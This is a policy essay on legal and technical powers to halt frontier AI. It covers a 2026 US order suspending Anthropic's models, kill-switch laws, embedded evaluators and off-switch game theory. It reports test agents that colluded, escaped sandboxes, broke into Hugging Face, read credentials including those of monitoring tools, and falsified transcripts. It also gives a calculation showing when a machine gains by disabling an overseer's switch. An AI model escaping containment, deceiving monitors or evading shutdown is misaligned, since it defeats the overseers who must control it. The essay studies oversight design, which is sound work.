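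| 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable, without success |
| 1 p.m. | By a company source's account, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| About 5:30 p.m. | The letter arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
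| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable worldwide |

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* how David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, explained the government's case. Sacks claimed that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorized Chinese access.

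Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. It also argued that no company can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would halt almost every new release in the industry.

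Anthropic ran those tests itself. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government had overreacted, but Anthropic had given her the report. On the public evidence, this was probably a false alarm, though the government may have known more than it disclosed. Still, it lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new classifier against this particular technique, which suggests the technique was its main concern. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

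The government left much about the order undisclosed. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence without explaining which military uses the models made possible. Two days later, members of Congress were still asking who could restore access and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

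### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The order left Americans free to use both models. But R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people open an account with an email address, and nobody asks their nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, because users can disguise their location and the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees.

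Even a very good nationality check would have left the company exposed. Suppose that a model has 200 million users, half of them foreign, and that the check catches 99.9 per cent of the foreigners. The number who get through is

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000,

and each of them might count as a violation. With criminal penalties in the letter and no time to build any check at all, withdrawing the models from everyone was the only safe way to comply.

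California's regulator can bar driverless taxis from certain roads because the cars track their location. Anthropic had no comparable information about its users, so it could only apply the order broadly, even though the order looked narrow on paper.

The partial return of Mythos on 26 June avoided the problem by using a list of organizations, which are much easier to identify than nationalities. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the new letter, which dropped the licence requirement for the listed organizations and their foreign employees. Anthropic already knew which organizations had Mythos, so the government could have used such a list on 12 June, and the defenders would not have lost access for two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had weakened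 allied countries' cyber defences.

### Weights, answers and running agents

Export law normally controls things that cross a border. A company can export a model by sending its weights abroad. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. Fable's weights stayed on the company's servers. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on the weights alone would have affected foreign employees but not ordinary users, and it might have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

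The government could instead try to control what the model produces. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain restricted items, which might include working instructions for a cyberattack. That would be a reason to block particular answers, but a weaker reason to block a foreigner who wants help with a spreadsheet, unless filters cannot separate the two kinds of request.

The June order covered access itself, which rests on the most doubtful reading of the law. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department's 2016 rule did not treat potential access to a technology as releasing it, and that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which Anthropic has complained about. But the rules exempt compiled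 software, which people can also reverse-engineer with effort. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the existing rules covered it. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Cutting off access to a model affects an agent that is already running, because the agent has to send the model a new request at each step. It doesn't affect everything the agent has already started. Perez distinguishes the model, the servers it runs on, the agent's own program, the server that program runs on, and the program's connections to other services. Different companies may control these parts. The program may still carry out the last instructions it received after it loses access to the model.

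If the delivery company's overnight agent had been running on Fable on 12 June, it would have lost its model at about 10 p.m., partway through moving the records. The company would have had a few hours' warning at most. Nobody in the Commerce Department could have known about the half-moved records, and Anthropic might not have known either. An access order would also not stop people from running a model whose weights they have already downloaded.

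### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. In late June OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and released it about two weeks later. According to Perez, the company complied under protest, and the government's influence came from voluntary 2024 agreements that give a Commerce Department testing centre early access to models.

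This was formally advisory monitoring, but OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best models within hours of declining a request. One person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. A monitor that has used a binding power once may not need to use it again, and its later advice can escape the scrutiny that an order would attract.

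### Stopping powers in Europe, Korea and the United States

The table compares the main legal provisions for stopping an AI system. The last is a bill, not a law.

| Provision | Who may act | Trigger | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That person's judgement | Halt the system with a stop button or similar |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The organization using a high-risk system | Reason to think that use under the instructions may present a risk | Suspend its own use, which is then a duty |
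| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate | Require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60(3) | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown |
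| US Executive Order 14,409 | Nobody | None | Nothing binding |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A defined incident has occurred | Order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown |

The first two EU provisions leave the decision to halt a system with the operator. Article 14 requires the company that puts a high-risk system on the market (the provider) to build it so that the people overseeing it can stop it in a safe state, but doesn't let a public authority stop it. Article 26 leaves the organization using the system to judge whether it has become dangerous, based on little more than the provider's instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that many agents won't count as high-risk systems, and that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

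Article 93 comes closer to the June order. A provider that refuses to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Perez reads the power as covering only a model's availability on the market, so the Commission could make a company stop offering a model in Europe but could not use the article to halt a particular agent that is malfunctioning.

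Korea's provision does apply to a running system and has a sensible trigger. Anyone who receives the request must comply unless they have good cause not to. The weakness is that the science minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an agency head might order a company to use a switch that doesn't exist. So many agencies also hold the power that it isn't clear which would act. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, pays for research into how the shutdown might work.

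US President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409 on 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter. The order calls for officials to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. It also provides that nothing in the relevant section authorizes mandatory licensing of new models. The Commerce Department then used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two new models.

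### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The sponsor's draft covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing. They would have to keep the ability to stop the model from answering, cut off all users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. In June, the ability to suspend a single account or pattern of use would have been the useful one.

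The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill lists four kinds of incident that would justify an order:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
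- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The list does not include jailbreaks, so the bill would not have authorized the order against Anthropic. If that order was a false alarm, the omission counts in the bill's favour. But if the main danger from a model like Mythos is that someone will use it to attack a power grid, the Secretary might have no authority to act on a serious jailbreak until after the attack. Even then the Secretary might lack authority, because the model would be doing what its user asked.

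The bill also excludes incidents that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began in a test, but the agents had escaped from the controlled environment. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the bill covers it.

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five more days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. If these deadlines had applied in June, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to object and might have waited until 19 June for a reply from the same official who had ordered the shutdown. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day. The company would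 have to preserve the model's weights and records and tell users what to expect, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress. The draft sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming.

Congress had not passed the bill as of 4 October 2026. Perez recorded on that date that the House had sent it to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. The bill had one cosponsor, Moran.

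### Forty instruments, seven binding

These gaps are typical of AI law. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements for stopping AI systems in only seven: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese rules and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system that is operating. California's law only requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels.

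The proportion depends somewhat on how the laws are counted. Thirteen of the forty are very similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one gives seven out of 28. Perez also left out vehicle codes and other laws for particular uses of AI, so the count omits the power to suspend a robotaxi permit. Powers to halt AI are scarcest for general-purpose models and the agents built on them. None of the forty laws covers the servers, processors or power supply that an agent runs on.

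Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published policies with conditions under which they would delay developing or releasing a model, but Perez found no commitment in those policies about stopping a model already in use.

### The case for an emergency power

Hardly anyone in the June dispute argued that the government should have no power to halt an AI model. Anthropic accepted in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger TheZvi dismisses the alleged jailbreak as just the request "fix this code", but says that the White House needs to be able to have a model taken offline and that Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

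The June episode also shows how officials act without a suitable law. They wanted to deal with a flaw in Fable's safeguards, but the rule available to them was about foreigners. It cut off British defenders and Anthropic's foreign engineers, while an American criminal would have kept access if the company had been able to sort its users by nationality. A law written for the purpose could have let officials name the flaw and demand a fix or a temporary block on one type of request. This seems the best reason for a statute, since governments will evidently intervene even without one.

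Lieu and Moran's supporters argue instead that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. Perez's incident data lend this some support. He found 35 incidents in which an agentic system caused harm and a stop was possible in principle but absent, and in 30 of them the missing element was technical. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, though, and only six involved software agents, so there is little evidence about systems like Fable. For software agents, requiring developers to build a working shutdown may matter more than giving the government the power to order one.

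### Misuse, error and dependent users

Political misuse is the most serious objection, and the June order gave some evidence for it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributes much of the conflict to poor relations between Anthropic and the administration. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly used the order to vindicate the Pentagon's earlier decision to blacklist the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. But an official told Axios that no other model matched Mythos, which would justify singling it out if true.

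Defenders of the statute can reply that officials did all this without one, and that a defined trigger, a report to Congress and court involvement would make it harder. That would be true only if the new law replaced the existing power. The draft bill doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from sending another export letter, so an administration with a grudge could use whichever power had the weaker safeguards.

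Officials can also be wrong. In June they acted within a day on a report from one company, and they had no agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. A scale like this would help, but the companies drafting it make the models it would be used to halt, so the government's own staff, or outside evaluators with access to the models, would need to do the scoring.

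Halting a model also affects its users, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry about businesses that build their operations on a model the government can switch off. Anthropic's other models kept working in June, so many customers could fall back on an older one, and the bill directs the Secretary to consider such measures. The fallback is worse for defenders, who lose their best tool while attackers can look for another model. Anthropic's tests indicate that weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to stop anyone from finding them.

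Perez's proposed emergency power would address several of these objections. Each order would give reasons, name the activity to be stopped, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. It would also state the conditions for resuming the activity and who may certify that the company has met them. If the June order had expired after three days, for example, the Commerce Department would have had to explain by the evening of 15 June, to renew it, what Fable could do for an attacker that GPT-5.5 could not. Anthropic had asked that question in its statement on the first night.

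## Outside evaluators and the stopping of AI agents

The Commerce Department acted against models that customers were already using. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and most of the damage came from an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The EU can make a company withdraw a model from the market, but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether even the EU's duty to report serious incidents covers a model that was never on the market.

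OpenAI's own staff could have stopped these agents at any time. They had several warnings between May and July and interrupted the tests once, for about two days. OpenAI has since given its responders a stricter rule, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to give outside evaluators access. The evaluators can see a good deal and publish some of it, but neither company has announced that they can halt a model or a test.

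### Warnings from May to July

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. The company omitted some of the safeguards in its commercial products to learn the full extent of what the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages, where the agents found they could leave notes for one another.

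The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, these made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes. Two staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and a researcher from Redwood Research found in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted to learn how the test scored them more than to steal the answers.

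| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July incident don't grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
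| 5 July | The package store has failed, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it | They take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an intrusion | |
| 17 July | OpenAI learns of the announcement | It asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
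| 19 July | A security tool flags odd use of credentials inside OpenAI | Staff investigate and begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files match some that Hugging Face has already replaced | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about the attack, and neither company knew that OpenAI's own agents had carried it out. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Hugging Face had protected its own servers in the meantime, but it couldn't stop the agents. Between 13 and 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

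The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders had found that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network, which the test didn't allow. Halting the run would have done little harm, since no customer depended on it and OpenAI could have repeated it later. Perhaps strange behaviour seemed normal to the responders in a test where models are supposed to attack things.

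Casar, a Democratic congressman who has pressed OpenAI for the logs, complained that the company let evaluations continue after both the June and July alerts (Casar, 2026). This is a little unfair to the responders, who took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July. But OpenAI restarted the tests two days later without understanding what the message board was for, and the agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July.

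Someone in the company had known about the board since late May. A monitor with full authority to halt the run would have done no better on 7 July than OpenAI's leaders if nobody had told it about the board.

### Half an hour to show that an alert is false

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in all training and testing where those models have tools. The monitors also examine what the agent does. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment.

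OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) adds that the company expects responders to pause the activity by default if they can't establish within 30 minutes of being paged that a severe alert is false.

The default reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the on-call staff had to decide whether the activity was bad enough to justify a stop, and they decided it wasn't. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they couldn't have done, because they had just traced it to something real. A stop would then have depended entirely on whether the alert counted as severe.

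The half hour is only part of the time that an agent can keep running. The whole delay is

*T* = *t*(detect) + *t*(notify) + *t*(verify) + *t*(stop),

and the 30-minute limit applies to *t*(verify). Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that OpenAI hasn't published a figure for the time from alert to stopped agent. If notifying staff also took its full half hour, an hour could pass before anyone began to stop anything.

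The shutdown in July was slow. OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs soon after it investigated the alert of 19 July, but did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. The company is building tools to find and halt tests by type across the organisation, and is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

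A default pause might have helped in this case. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents were reading passwords and keys from a store that held 956 of them, and at 16:48 one agent created a new administrator account. A pause at 12:33 would have come more than two hours before either event. However, the alert came from a security tool, not a chain-of-thought monitor, and staff linked it to ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 they might not have known which activity to pause.

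OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time, even if notifying and verifying took an hour. But OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this incident, so detecting it is an easy test. A more convincing point is that OpenAI already had such monitors in May and June but wasn't running them on these tests.

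Rep. Greg Casar and other members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, and the company replied on 31 August. Casar's office made the reply public two days later in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). OpenAI told the lawmakers that engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). In its August post, OpenAI calls fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems the "end goal".

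Automatic shutdown would cut the time for notifying and verifying to almost nothing, but it would also produce more false alarms. That is worthwhile for an internal test, where wrongly halting a run wastes some computing time and annoys a few researchers. It is less worthwhile for an agent in the middle of a customer's work, such as the one moving the delivery company's records. The operator keeps the power either way, because OpenAI decides what the monitors look for, rates the alerts, employs the people who answer them and can rewrite the rule.

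### The investigation by METR and Redwood

The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Its report came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the message board's first weeks and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's handling of its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem were also out of scope. The outside evaluators' job was to explain what the agents had done, so any explanation of why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June has to come from OpenAI, which is still reviewing its procedures.

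Even within those limits, the investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts of agents at work, far too many to read. At only an hour per transcript, reading them all would take three people 43 ten-hour days. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and METR warns that these agents are often unreliable.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked, always on a small scale, by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both findings could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR checked, but a third-party monitor that will halt a run based on a log needs to know which record it has.

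OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report.

A footnote in the report reveals more about the investigators' independence. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they acknowledge that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, and I see no reason to doubt them, but investigators who need a company's goodwill to be invited back will sometimes choose the gentler of two fair wordings.

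Critics blamed OpenAI more than METR. Casar described "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to the company on 9 September about reports that it had restricted independent auditing. One reader commented on METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, asking for a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board. If companies won't agree to this, the reader wanted a law to impose it after serious incidents.

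Casar also asked how often in the past year one of OpenAI's internal models had acted outside its authorised limits. By his account, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered that question. An outside monitor would need that number to judge whether a new alert was unusual.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, and Anthropic pledged to do so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the accord commits them to independent external auditors, but that the oversight is voluntary. A company could therefore ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

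Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI followed on 16 November, when it signed agreements with its four assessors.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish | Announced power to delay or halt |
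|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions that it may dispute in public | None |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves | None |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential material | None |

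A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. The restriction on publishing could matter a great deal, because an evaluator might first hear about something like the late May sighting in casual conversation.

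In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge to give them access like an employee's. Instead, OpenAI gives each assessor the access that OpenAI thinks the evaluation needs. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, which is plausible because the accord seems to ask for less than Altman promised.

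Money and tenure also limit the evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. The evaluators' open letter earlier in the year argued against this kind of commercial tie. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would cover their own costs, which would remove one form of pressure but favour nonprofits with rich donors.

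Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who evaluates them. Engagements of six weeks or four months are short enough that a company hardly needs a right to dismiss an inconvenient evaluator, because it can wait for the engagement to end and invite another.

### Would a veto help?

The restart on 7 July is the best case for giving an evaluator a veto. OpenAI wanted its test results, and it had just fixed the fault it knew about. An evaluator with no interest in the results could have refused to let the tests resume until someone explained how the agents had gained control of the package store. The tests were already stopped, so waiting another week would have harmed nobody.

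This would have required the evaluator to learn about the May sighting, or at least to keep asking until somebody mentioned it. An evaluator who talks to several teams might connect facts that each team holds separately. METR's access at Anthropic seems well suited to this, because the company encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

Acting during a run is harder. METR estimates that a full independent investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A decision to pause a run wouldn't have to wait that long, because it requires much less evidence than an explanation of what went wrong. An outsider who received the same alert as OpenAI's responders could follow their rule of pausing the run unless someone shows within half an hour that the alert is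 false.

Someone would have to be awake to receive it. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 full-time staff working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. If METR's six people at Anthropic took this on, fewer than two would be left for everything else.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that it will spend most of its capacity keeping up with Anthropic's documents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can give the bank orders.

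An evaluator who knows little about a test could easily halt it for the wrong reason. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an outsider who saw one attacking a server might be seeing it do the assigned task. OpenAI's staff may have made the opposite mistake on 27 June by treating a real escape as part of the exercise. Agreeing on a limit before the run would help with both errors. For example, a ban on internet access is easy to check, and agents had broken that limit by 26 May.

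The cost of a wrongful halt depends on what the evaluator can stop. OpenAI has said that its pause in training after the incident came at "significant cost", and a nonprofit couldn't compensate the company for even a short delay to a large training run. Liability for such losses would deter evaluators from using a veto, while full immunity would give them little reason to be careful. The company could bear the possible losses if the veto covered only internal tests and each pause lapsed after two or three days unless a board committee extended it.

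Giving an outside evaluator a veto could also make the company less careful. If the evaluator doesn't stop a run, staff may assume it has approved the run, and the company's lawyers would argue the same after an accident.

Capture is a more serious objection, because a veto would give companies a stronger motive to pick accommodating evaluators. METR has admitted to thinking about future access even when it could only publish. An evaluator that could delay a valuable run would have more to lose by using its power. A veto granted by contract would therefore need a fixed term that the company could not end over a dispute, and someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator.

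Attackers, including the agents themselves, would also target the power to halt. The secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If an evaluator's stop command were software on the same network, agents might find a way to disable it. A telephone call to a responder with a duty to pause the run would be slower but harder to interfere with from inside a sandbox.

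Permission to resume needs even more protection than the order to stop. During the attack, one agent hesitated because it recognised that Hugging Face's real systems were outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

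## Machines that must obey stop commands from two parties

A stop command can reach an AI agent and still fail. The agent's training may have made continuing more rewarding than obeying, or the agent may obey someone with no right to give the order. Theorists have studied the first problem for more than a decade, but nearly always with one human and one switch. Some of their results change when both an operator and a third-party monitor can stop the agent.

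### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with a machine that is about to act and doesn't know *U*, the value a human will place on the result. The machine can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth *U*; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch it off. Its only aim is to get the human the highest value.

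A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of *U* and 0 every time, so on average it is worth at least as much as either alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose the value of an action, *U*, is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting for the human to decide has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human stops every bad action. A machine that aims to maximize *U* therefore has a good reason to leave its off switch alone.

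The result depends on the machine's uncertainty. If the machine is certain that *U* is +10, waiting gains nothing and risks a mistaken stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine certain of *U* should wait only if the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. But designers can't just make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no information about what people want can't do useful work.

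Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is worth

7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*,

which is 5.7 at an error rate of 10 per cent. It falls to 1, the value of acting at once, when *e* reaches about 46 per cent, so in this example the human can be wrong nearly half the time before the machine does better alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to tasks with many steps, in which the machine learns from rewards when to ask.

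### A second person with a switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left a second human to future work. The extension that follows is an illustration, not a published result. An operator and a monitor can each stop the action, and each errs independently 10 per cent of the time. A good action goes ahead only if both allow it, with probability 0.81. A bad one goes ahead only if both miss it, with probability 0.01. Waiting is then worth

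7 × 0.81 − 6 × 0.01 = 5.61.

| | Bad outcome is −20 | Bad outcome is −200 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | −53 |
| Wait for one person | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Wait for two, with independent errors | 5.61 | 5.07 |
| Wait for two who always err together | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Wait for two who miss the same hazards but raise separate false alarms | 5.07 | −0.33 |

When the bad outcome is −20, the second person does slightly more harm than good, because the extra false alarms lose more points than the extra catches save. When it is −200, the second person adds nearly 5 points. The gains and losses are equal at about −23.

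In the first column, a machine that would never disable its only switch gains 0.09 by disabling the second switch when it has two. The calculation that makes it accept one supervisor can therefore make it evade another, unless tampering carries a penalty or the stakes are high.

Correlated errors remove most of the benefit. If *c* is the probability that both people err on the same action, waiting is worth 5.6 + *c* in the first column and 5.6 − 53*c* in the second. The value of *c* is 0.01 if their errors are independent and 0.1 if they are identical. Halfway between those values, waiting is worth about 2.7 in the −200 case, roughly half its value with independent errors.

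The last row shows a worse result, where the operator and monitor read the same log. Both will miss whatever the log leaves out, but different harmless entries may alarm each of them. Adding a monitor who relies entirely on the operator's evidence can therefore be worse than having no monitor, and in the −200 case the machine would do better to switch itself off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently, which makes a second person look less useful. They assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and allow an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, a person wrongly stops the +10 action about 12 per cent of the time, fails to stop the −20 action about 2 per cent of the time, and practically never fails to stop one worth −200. A second person would then add almost nothing but false alarms, and in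 the −200 case the value would fall from about 6.2 to 5.4.

That model describes careless mistakes better than misreadings of evidence. OpenAI's on-call staff may have misread the evidence when they let an ExploitGym run continue before the attack on Hugging Face, even though a great deal was at stake. A fixed error rate is probably more accurate for misreadings.

### Different aims and different information

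The calculation also assumes that both people judge the same *U*. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the delivery company and −15 to the customers whose records it would expose. The company allows it, and a monitor acting for the customers stops it. A machine that counts only the company's interests treats the halt as a loss of 10, so it has the same reason to avoid the monitor as to hide the switch from the toddler. If the machine also counts the customers' interests, the action is worth −5 and stopping is better. But the operator usually sets the machine's objective and has little reason to include people whom only the monitor represents.

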